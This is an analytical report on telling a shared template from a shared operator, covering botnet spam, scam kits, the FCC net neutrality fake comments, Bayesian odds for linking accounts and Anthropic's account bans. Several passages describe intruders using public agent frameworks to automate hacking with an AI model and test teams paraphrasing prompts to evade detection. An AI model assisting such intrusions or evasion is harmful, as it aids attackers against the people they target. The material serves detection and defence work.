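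Cutwail supplied the system for making templates, but its clients supplied the text. Stone-Gross and colleagues identified nine clients and found that each one's content was unique, even when two ran the same type of campaign. Comparing wording would probably have kept the clients apart. Grouping by topic would have done worse, because it would have merged the five clients who sent phishing emails and split a client who sent both phishing emails and advertisements for medicines.

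Comparing the sending computers, as the Hotmail researchers did, could have merged the clients too. An infected computer might connect to several of Cutwail's control servers over time, and so send mail for more than one client. The resulting cluster would help shut down the botnet, but would not identify who sent a particular phishing email.

The researchers used data on the servers to distinguish the owners from the clients. Every database contained the same core set of usernames and passwords, which suggested that one group had set up all the servers and rented them out. Other accounts appeared on only some servers, and the researchers used these to work out which servers each client had rented. One client had at least eight copies of the spam software. The researchers couldn't identify the client for four other copies.

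Some AI-written campaigns have also been run with rented tools. Anthropic describes a platform, linked to an Istanbul technology company, that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site aimed mainly at Malaysia. The company sold access to the platform. If two customers ran their own campaigns on such a platform, their prompts would probably share a structure that neither had written.

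### Shared scripts

Cutwail's clients wrote their own emails, but many scammers reuse text that someone else wrote. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* analysed 175,430 scam conversations posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. The researchers used k-means to group the messages by embedding, then used HDBSCAN to look for tighter groups inside each cluster. The largest of these tighter groups was made up of fake notices about undeliverable parcels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

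The study interprets this kind of consistency as a sign of "shared templates and coordinated operations", but its evidence supports shared templates much better than coordination. The parcel messages were nearly identical except for the name of the courier, such as the US Postal Service, Canada Post or Royal Mail. One gang working in several countries could have sent them all, but so could many gangs that had each bought the same phishing kit, a package of ready-made messages and fake websites. The researchers connect the parcel messages to such kits.

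Phone numbers don't establish whether similar messages came from different operators, because scammers can fake or rent numbers. The researchers chose not to infer who owned the numbers, since such inferences are error-prone at scale. They compared countries instead, and found that messages from North American numbers were about as similar to one another as messages from numbers elsewhere. They suggest that fraud networks may use numbers from several countries, but separate customers of one kit could produce the same result.

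The country figures also contain mistakes. The paper counts +61, Australia's country code, as Philippine. It reports both that all the numbers in one road-toll scam came from the Philippines and that 54 per cent did.

A better test would be whether the messages led victims to the same servers. The phishing study publicised by NC State used this kind of evidence.

### Public software

An agent framework is a program that divides a task into steps and repeatedly prompts an AI model to carry them out. Anyone can download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that automate breaking into computer systems.

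Anthropic found that two unconnected intruders had used public frameworks of this kind. One, which it calls GTG-50020, was a Russian speaker who stole data for money, first from hotel booking companies and then from the AI industry. The other, GTG-50029, was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, think tanks and media organisations. Anthropic names PentAGI as an example but doesn't say whether both intruders used it, and it doesn't publish their prompts.

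If two unrelated operators used the same framework, much of the text in their requests would be the same. Suppose a framework puts 2,000 words of standing instructions before a 100-word task description. The two operators' requests would share 1,998 of their 2,198 distinct three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.91, even if their tasks had nothing in common.

An analyst can download the framework and delete its text from both requests before comparing them. That should leave the intruders' own instructions and targets. Deleting the text works less well if someone has modified the framework, and Anthropic reports that several operations ran on public frameworks or versions derived from them.

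Clustering by software could also separate accounts that belong to the same operation. Anthropic investigated several groups of accounts whose users it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. The groups seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation.

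Ordinary workplace software can also make prompts similar. According to Anthropic, two Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or staff independently asked Claude for help with the same problems in a government case management system. Putting both units in one cluster would be reasonable for an investigator interested in the Iranian state, but it would be a false merge for one who wanted to know which unit was watching a particular dissident.

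### Lawful mass campaigns

US federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed regulations, and advocacy groups often write a comment for supporters to submit, which can produce thousands of nearly identical comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They define a mass comment campaign as one in which an organised group distributes a text that many people submit word for word or with small edits.

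Each person who signs a prewritten comment decides to take part. An investigator who attributed the comments to one operator would dismiss thousands of real people because they used the same text.

Spangher and colleagues clustered the comments with MinHash and then had a language model extract arguments from representative comments in each cluster. This suited their purpose because extra copies of a letter add no new arguments, but it would be the wrong way to count supporters. Counting clusters instead of comments also changes the results. They could link only about 18 per cent of all comments to a reply from an agency, but 27 to 87 per cent of clusters, depending on the agency.

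MinHash would produce the same clusters whether the messages' signatories were real people or an organiser had invented them all. An investigator has to check the signatories as well as the text to find out which is true.

### The net neutrality comments

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat traffic from all websites equally. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadband, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules and received about 22 million comments. Both sides had organised letter-writing campaigns.

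#### What the text showed

For *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao first used MD5 to find exact copies among the net neutrality comments, which left 2,955,182 different texts. He turned each text into an embedding by averaging its word vectors, then clustered the embeddings in two passes, the second with HDBSCAN. He found nearly 150 clusters, and fewer than 800,000 comments that were neither copies nor part of a cluster.

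The largest cluster in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million comments, almost all of them different. Someone had used a program to swap synonyms into a fixed set of sentences. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) shows how this worked. One sentence could begin "I urge you", "I advocate you" or "I encourage you", and had five more places where the words could change. Multiplying the options gives

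3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440

versions of that sentence alone. No three consecutive words in it are fixed, so two versions may have no three-word shingle in common. Embeddings could still group them because the meaning hardly changed.

Kao concluded that the 1.3 million comments were fake, but acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that email addresses and timing could provide more evidence. The Technology Policy Institute points out that a fill-in-the-blank comment isn't necessarily fraudulent, since a real person may have chosen the words and signed it. It also found 325,498 comments made from a similar template on the other side of the debate.

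The exact copies were even harder to judge. Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket*, an analysis by a data consultancy, found that about 90 per cent or more of the comments on each side were form letters. (Internet providers funded the analysis, according to a headline quoted in Pixel Envy's *Garbage Report Funded by ISPs*.) One sentence supporting net neutrality appeared 7,569,190 times. Nobody could tell from the number of copies alone whether millions of people had clicked a button or one person had run a program.

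The email addresses made the second explanation much more likely. More than 7.75 million comments had addresses from domains that Emprata traced to a throwaway email service. The Technology Policy Institute found that ten such domains each accounted for roughly the same number of comments. A program rotating through a list of domains would produce that even split, which would be unlikely if millions of people had acted separately.

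Timing was more ambiguous. The Pew Research Center (2017) reported nine occasions when more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. But the FCC accepted bulk uploads, so an honest organisation could have spent weeks collecting signatures and then submitted them all at once.

#### What the records added

BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* used the FCC's bulk upload records to trace Kao's cluster to Media Bridge, a political consultancy in Virginia that had uploaded 1.9 million comments. Some were the computer-generated statements Kao had found, and the rest used a handful of prewritten texts. Kao's clustering had therefore found a real campaign but separated it from other comments by the same uploader.

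The reporters also compared the email addresses with data stolen in earlier breaches. They found that 94 per cent of the addresses in Media Bridge's upload appeared in one breach. Media Bridge denied fraud and said it had submitted the comments openly.

The New York Attorney General obtained internal company documents and published her findings in 2021. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that about 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign hired six companies that were supposed to recruit commenters with offers such as gift cards.

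BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes how one part of the campaign worked. The coalition hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed to send comments, but none had. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from stolen data, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. BuzzFeed News identifies the firm as LCX Digital, although the Attorney General's report doesn't name it.

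Three other companies were responsible for about 5.4 million comments, nearly all fraudulent. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* names them as Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, which agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" (Fortune, 2021).

The table compares the two sets of findings for the comments that favoured repeal.

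| Question | Kao's analysis of the text | Upload records and the Attorney General's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone mass-produce the comments? | Yes, at least 1.3 million from one template | Yes, and one consultancy uploaded comments made from that template |
| How many were fake? | At least 1.3 million, possibly several million | More than 8.5 million |
| Who produced them? | Unknown | Several companies, working for one industry group |
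| Had the people named agreed? | Unknown, though Kao suspected not | No, in the 1.5 million cases attributed to the advertising firm |
| Did the client know of the fraud? | Unknown | No evidence of direct knowledge |

Clustering correctly identified the template and indicated that more fakes were likely. But the 1.3 million comments Kao identified were only about 15 per cent of the industry campaign's fakes. Kao and Emprata each counted about 8.6 million comments in favour of repeal, so if the Attorney General's figure is correct, nearly all of them were fake.

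Many of these fake comments were exact copies of a few texts and looked just like lawful form letters. The synonyms were meant to make the comments look independent, but they made Kao more suspicious. An honest campaign has little reason to hide that its supporters are signing the same letter.

Counting clusters wouldn't have revealed how many operators there were either. The industry's campaign had one client and six hired companies, some with subcontractors. Even the upload records led only to the consultancy that submitted the comments. Only the Attorney General's investigation established that an advertising firm further down the chain had made up the consent.

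### Telling a shared source from a shared operator

Unusual mistakes are good evidence that texts have a common source. Messages in Kao's cluster repeated the phrase "is a exploitation of the open Internet", which many people would be unlikely to write independently. But anyone who copied the template would have copied the mistake too, so a shared mistake is much weaker evidence of a common operator. Kao didn't measure how often unrelated campaigns share such mistakes.

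Private details can be stronger evidence, and BuzzFeed News measured how often they matched. Media Bridge argued that its 94 per cent match with the stolen data proved nothing, because most Americans' details have appeared in some breach. The reporters therefore checked the other major uploaders. None had more than 50 per cent of its addresses in that breach, or matched any other breach as closely as Media Bridge matched this one.

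A single matching address would still be weak evidence, since up to half of another uploader's addresses might also match. The copied details were more distinctive. When the reporters checked 100 random comments, they found names and street addresses exactly as they appeared in the stolen data, including an address with underscores instead of spaces. Elsewhere in the upload, "Luke Skywalker" had the same American street address as in the breach.

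Even this doesn't prove that one operator was responsible. A hacker had posted links to the stolen data on Twitter in 2016, so two unrelated companies could have copied the same records, errors included. The test also covered only one set of comments.

Reuse of a private list should be better evidence of a common operator, because fewer people have access to the list. About 100,000 names and addresses from comments in a dispute over cable boxes reappeared a year later in Media Bridge's net neutrality upload, with 99.9 per cent of them unchanged. But the FCC had published the earlier comments on its website, so an outsider could have copied the names and addresses from there. The Attorney General's investigators ruled this out by establishing that the advertising firm had reused information it had supplied itself.

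The most useful evidence that two AI prompts come from the same operator may be an unpublished change to a public template. Unrelated accounts may use the same template, but far fewer people could have added the same paragraph with the same spelling mistake. Before relying on such a match, an analyst would need to collect the public versions of the template and check that nobody had sold or shared the modified one.

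This has been tested much less than the comparison with stolen data. The closest case is the Iranian opposition network, where Anthropic found the same private instructions in every workspace. Anthropic also knew where several of the users worked, so the case doesn't show how reliable the instructions would have been as evidence on their own. A proper test would take modified prompts from operators already identified and count how often two unrelated operators made the same change.

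## How much other evidence is needed before accounts are treated as one operator's?

Matching wording alone is rarely enough to treat two accounts as one operator's. A large service has so many unrelated accounts that some will match by coincidence, and these can easily outnumber the operator's own. An investigator usually also needs at least one signal that strangers with matching text would be unlikely to share.

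### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the investigator's odds, before considering the evidence, that two accounts share an operator, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the accounts share an operator, divided by its probability if they don't.

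Suppose a service has ten million accounts, and an investigator has identified one that belongs to a small agency. The agency runs ten others. The prior odds that any other account belongs to the agency are 10 to 10 million, or 1 to 1,000,000. All ten accounts use the agency's template, and so does one unrelated account in 10,000. An agency account is therefore 10,000 times as likely to match the template as an unrelated one, so a match raises the odds to 1 to 100. The ten agency accounts match, but so do 1,000 unrelated ones.

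Now suppose the agency set up all its accounts with the same unusual browser configuration, which one stranger in 1,000 also has. If the configuration is unrelated to the template, only one of the 1,000 strangers whose messages match the template will have it. That leaves ten agency accounts and one stranger, so the odds that any one of these accounts belongs to the agency are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

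Prior odds this low are realistic. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, by Smith, Ehrett and Warren, covers four topics on Twitter in which the company had identified covert campaigns. Among accounts that posted about Black Lives Matter in June 2016, 121 of about 70,000 belonged to a Russian operation, so the chance that two accounts picked at random both belonged to it was about one in 330,000. For an Iranian operation during the 2020 American election, the chance was about one in 3.5 million. The researchers chose these topics because they knew campaigns were active there, so the odds elsewhere would usually be lower.

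Misuse of AI systems can be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002 per cent of conversations, or one in 50,000. A detector that flagged one in 1,000 innocent conversations would flag about fifty of them for each real violation.

### When the signals are not independent

Multiplying by 1,000 is correct only if the browser configuration is as rare among strangers with matching text as it is among strangers in general. If A is the text match and B is the second signal, the second likelihood ratio has to be

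P(B | same operator, A) / P(B | different operators, A)

The 1,000 strangers may match because they downloaded the same program, which also sets up the browser. If one in twenty of them has the configuration, 50 strangers remain alongside the ten agency accounts. The odds that a remaining account belongs to the agency are then 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent. An investigator who assumed that the matching messages and the browser configuration were independent would still report 91 per cent.

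Two measures of the same text are an extreme case of overlapping evidence. If two prompts share nearly all their shingles, their embeddings will almost certainly be close too. Once the shingle match is known, the embedding match has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and adds almost nothing, however high its score.

A shared payment card is weak evidence of a common operator if it belongs to a reseller that also gives its customers the template. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 matching strangers bought their access from that reseller, and all ten agency accounts use the card too. The odds that a matching account with that card belongs to the agency are then 10 to 200, or about 5 per cent. The card identifies only the reseller, and shared network addresses and registration dates would do the same.

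A paragraph that the agency had privately added to the template would be much better evidence. If only one in 1,000 of the reseller's other customers has the same paragraph, the odds rise from 1:20 to 50:1.

| Evidence | Agency accounts left | Strangers left | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 million | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Text match | 10 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
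| Text match and an independent signal | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Text match and a signal from the same program | 10 | 50 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Text match and a reseller's card | 10 | 200 | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Text match, reseller's card and private paragraph | 10 | 0.2 on average | 50 to 1 | 98% |

In a real case, the investigator has to estimate these likelihood ratios. The figure of one stranger in 10,000 has to come from comparing the agency's text with many unrelated accounts, and the figure for the private paragraph from the reseller's own customers.

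### Networks of unlikely overlap

Researchers who study social media seldom see accounts' payment cards or devices, so they look for unusual overlap in what accounts do publicly. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure that many later studies have used. The analyst chooses a kind of trace, such as the images an account posts, and records which accounts left which traces. Software then measures the similarity of each pair of accounts, discards all but the strongest links, and reports the groups that remain connected.

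The team tried this in five case studies on Twitter, covering American elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrencies. They linked accounts by their names, images, hashtag sequences, reposts and the timing of their posts, and in each study they found groups of accounts that were probably coordinated. They typically kept only the strongest 0.5 to 1 per cent of links, since they don't regard similar content alone as evidence of coordination. They also advise checking the results by hand, because people who press the same share button on a website, for example, can produce identical posts without knowing one another.

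Keeping a fixed percentage of links, such as the strongest 1 per cent, always leaves some accounts linked, even if nobody coordinated anything. A null model, which estimates how much overlap would arise by chance, would avoid this, but Pacheco and colleagues left that to future work.

In a large dataset, many pairs of accounts can share sources by chance. Suppose 49,333 accounts each repost 20 sources, picked at random from a list of 2,000. Any two accounts have about one chance in 1.2 million of sharing five or more sources. But that many accounts make 1.2 billion pairs, so about a thousand pairs would share that many by chance. Real people with the same politics would overlap far more, because they don't choose sources at random.

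The number 49,333 comes from Elmas and colleagues, who applied the procedure to posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. They kept only the strongest 0.001 per cent of links, about 12,000 of the possible pairs. They compared accounts on five signals and linked two accounts if any one signal was strong enough. This is a sensible way to find more suspects, but it doesn't multiply the evidence as in the agency example. No pair of accounts in their final network was linked by more than one signal, so requiring two would have left no links.

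Elmas and colleagues' results also show how much lawful activity such a network can contain. Of 191 widely reposted messages in the 11 groups, 12 were misleading, all from three groups. The researchers thought four other groups looked more like open organising. In one, the accounts had pasted a Quaker lobbying organisation's ceasefire appeal word for word. Even that case was uncertain, because the accounts did little but repost, and the researchers suspected that some or all might be bots.

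*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025) similarly reports that techniques designed to expose deceptive influence operations mostly detected other activity, including media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, and advertising networks promoting gambling and scams.

### A model that combines content with account traits

The method of Smith, Ehrett and Warren comes closer to the odds calculation. It looks for accounts that promote the same stories and also share the same suspicious traits. Many honest people share a hashtag, and many have new or empty profiles, but a group in which both are unusually common is harder to explain as coincidence.

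The researchers gave the software five weak warning signs, which they call flags:

- a profile with no description
- fewer than 100 posts
- posts that other accounts had duplicated many times
- an unusual program for posting
- more than 100 posts a day on average

Hashtags stood for stories. The software first picked 40 hashtags whose users were flagged at an unusually high rate. It gave more weight to rates based on more users, so a hashtag with 100 flagged users out of 200 counted as more suspicious than one with a single flagged user out of two.

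The software then modeled every account as belonging to one of four hidden clusters. One cluster is very large, has average rates of flags and hashtags, and represents ordinary users. The other three are small and may have much higher rates. The software used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that each account belonged to each cluster. Its input did not identify which accounts belonged to the campaigns or which flags would matter.

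The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as an analyst works down the list from the most suspicious account. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores the campaign's share of all accounts.

| Topic | Country behind the campaign | Campaign accounts | All accounts, approx. | Random ranking | Flags only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
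| Xinjiang, 2021 | China (two operations) | About 1,300 | 450,000 | 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | China | About 2,100 | 970,000 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| US election, 2020 | Iran | 59 | 110,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | Russia | 121 | 70,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Combining the two kinds of evidence helped in every case, and greatly for Xinjiang and Hong Kong. On the other two topics, an analyst would still have had to examine many innocent accounts. Even a version of the model that was given the correct answers scored only 0.49 on each of those topics, so part of the problem was that the flags didn't suit the campaigns.

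The Xinjiang figures show why rare signals are so valuable. In the larger operation, 98 per cent of accounts had no profile description, compared with 21 per cent of other accounts. The hashtag #xinjiang appeared in 93 per cent of the operation's accounts and 12 per cent of the others. If the two traits were independent among ordinary users, about 11,000 ordinary accounts would have both, against about 1,100 from the operation, so an account with both would have only a 9 per cent chance of belonging to it. (A simplified version of the model reports high probabilities from these same two traits, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.)

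A much rarer hashtag, #unhumanrightscouncil, appeared in 6 per cent of the operation's accounts but only 0.003 per cent of the others. Combined with an empty profile, it would pick out about 70 accounts from the operation and three ordinary ones, so a matching account would have about a 96 per cent chance of belonging to the operation. This hashtag is far better evidence about a particular account that used it, although the researchers call it less effective because it misses most of the operation.

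The model's answers also varied a lot from run to run, so the researchers averaged 20 runs for most topics and 40 for Black Lives Matter. One run on Xinjiang put the two Chinese operations in separate clusters and found all 89 accounts of the smaller one without a mistake, but the researchers had picked that run because it separated them. The scores measure how well the model agreed with Twitter's investigators, who could have missed accounts. A high probability means only that an account resembles a suspicious group, which may have several operators.

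### How sure should a company be before it acts?

The answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to the campaign, a the harm of acting against an innocent account, and b the harm of leaving a campaign account alone. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × a, and doing nothing has an expected harm of p × b. Acting is better when

p / (1 − p) > a / b

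If a wrongful ban is twenty times as bad as missing one of the agency's accounts, the company should ban only when the odds are above 20 to 1. The 10 to 1 odds from the text match and an independent signal wouldn't be enough. If the company banned sixty accounts at 10 to 1, it should expect five or six to be innocent. A brief staff check does much less harm. If a needless check is only a two-hundredth as bad as missing a campaign account, odds of 1 to 200 would justify one, and the text match alone would be enough.

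Removing the most active accounts in a coordinated group can also fail to reduce the harm. Elmas and colleagues simulated removing the 30 accounts that reposted the most widely shared messages, and every misleading message kept at least some of its coordinated reposters. When they instead removed the 30 accounts that had most often reposted the misleading messages, they eliminated 37 per cent of those reposts.

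The wording of a company's rule also affects what it has to prove. Mannocci and colleagues quote Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation, which required the company to reliably attribute the manipulation to a government or state-linked actor. Facebook's 2021 category of "coordinated social harm" covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules, so Facebook doesn't need to show that the accounts have one operator.

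A public accusation requires the most evidence, since it names somebody and is difficult to take back. In practice, attributions range from compelling evidence against a named organisation to mere finger-pointing, according to NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Information Influence Operations*. Academic research offers limited help because scholars have paid little attention to identifying who is behind coordinated campaigns, according to Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*.

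### Anthropic's rule, bans and appeals

Anthropic wrote in its December 2024 *Clio* paper that it did not take automated enforcement action based solely on Clio's clusters. It treats them as leads to check further. This fits the calculation above, in which a match in content justifies little more than further investigation.

The rule applies to clusters, however, not to all of Anthropic's enforcement. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that classifiers detect violations and enforce its policies in real time. Anthropic (2026) also reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, which makes it unlikely that a person studies each ban.

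The number of appeals in the same period comes from 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures. For the three earlier half-years, the table uses Anthropic's reports of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
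| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes per ban, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals don't show which. They also cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and don't separate out accounts banned for coordination.

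新智元 takes the low success rate as a sign that appeals are almost useless, but many of the 89 per cent that failed may have come from people whom Anthropic was right to ban. Nor can we conclude that only 3.7 bans in 1,000 were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Some of those were presumably operators who opened another account, and others may have been innocent people who gave up. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic could have staff who hadn't seen the original decisions review a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

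### The privacy objection

Software that can link an operator's accounts can also link the accounts of people who have done nothing wrong, such as a journalist who keeps an investigation separate from everyday work, or someone who asks about an illness from an account without their name on it. They may have opened a second account so that nobody would connect it with the first. The privacy research on anonymous prompts described earlier shows that this risk exists, at least for some programmers.

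The objection applies even if the company never bans anyone by mistake. To find the agency's ten accounts, the software has to compare them with everybody else's. If staff then read the conversations of every account with matching text, they would read those of a hundred strangers for each of the agency's accounts. *Clio* also raises the problem of group privacy, where aggregated results reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

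Anthropic says only a few authorised staff can see the safety results that can be traced to individual accounts. According to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the research version of Clio never analyses a particular person's behaviour. The *Clio* paper says designated staff review flagged conversations by hand in a secure environment. It also says Anthropic regularly audits its privacy protections, and that it consulted civil liberties experts and made changes in response.

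These measures reduce the risk that an employee will look up a friend or a celebrity. Human review can also catch a false merge before somebody loses an account over it. But the review is itself an intrusion, since a person reads messages the user thought were private. Restricting access also doesn't stop a company from linking accounts, and once it has recorded that two accounts belong to one person, others may demand the record. Anthropic says it processes requests from governments and police that may cover the content of conversations as well as account records. The experts Anthropic consulted about Clio also raised the issue of government access.

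A company could reduce the intrusion by checking account records and comparing coded signatures of the text before anyone reads a conversation. Staff would read conversations only once the odds that the accounts shared an operator passed a set level, and the company would delete any link that turned out to be innocent. Users who wanted to keep two accounts unconnected would still have to trust the company to follow this procedure.

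### What a proper test would contain

None of the studies so far tests the whole inference, from similar messages to a shared operator, under the conditions an AI company faces. In *Conceptual Framework and Methods for the Analysis of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci (2025) attributes the slow progress in evaluating such methods partly to a shortage of labelled data and platforms' restrictions on access. AI companies have the data, so they could run a much better test, preferably one that outsiders design and for which outsiders keep the correct answers.

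The test would need accounts whose operators were identified without using the clusters. A company could hire several teams, give each some accounts and a task such as producing fake reviews, and mix their prompts into real traffic, much as the Telegram researchers mixed invented campaigns with real channels. It could also add old cases that investigators had settled with other evidence, as subpoenas and upload records settled much of the net neutrality affair.

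Some teams should know how the software works and try to defeat it by paraphrasing both their prompts and their outputs, dividing the work between languages and changing their template halfway through. Other, unrelated teams should buy access from the same reseller, so that they share cards, addresses and even accounts. One team should spread its work over several resellers. If the software groups all of a reseller's customers as one operator, the test should count that as a false merge, even if the reseller is suspicious.

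Testing on innocent accounts that send similar messages is just as important. These could include students with the same assignment, supporters of a charity who use its form letter, customers of one writing app, and strangers who copied a popular prompt. Testing on randomly chosen accounts would be far too easy, because most of them look nothing like a campaign.

The lookalikes would also have to be numerous. If the software examines n unrelated accounts and links none of them to an operator, the true rate of false links, p, could still be well above zero. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is the value for which

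(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. To support a claim that fewer than one stranger in 10,000 would match, the company would need about 30,000 unrelated accounts without a single false link. Counting pairs would make the test look larger than it is. Sixty accounts make 1,770 pairs, but if all sixty people copied one prompt from the same website, the pairs are hardly independent observations.

The company should fix its thresholds before the test, then publish the rates of false merges and false splits at each one. It should give separate figures for different languages and political communities, since the Telegram experiment showed that errors can fall mainly on one group. It should also measure how often unrelated accounts share both signals in each pair, because that would show which likelihood ratios an investigator can safely multiply.

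Finally, the test should check whether the reported probabilities are accurate. If investigators report 91 per cent confidence in each of 1,000 links, about 910 of the links should be correct. If only 170 are correct, the investigators have probably counted the same evidence twice.
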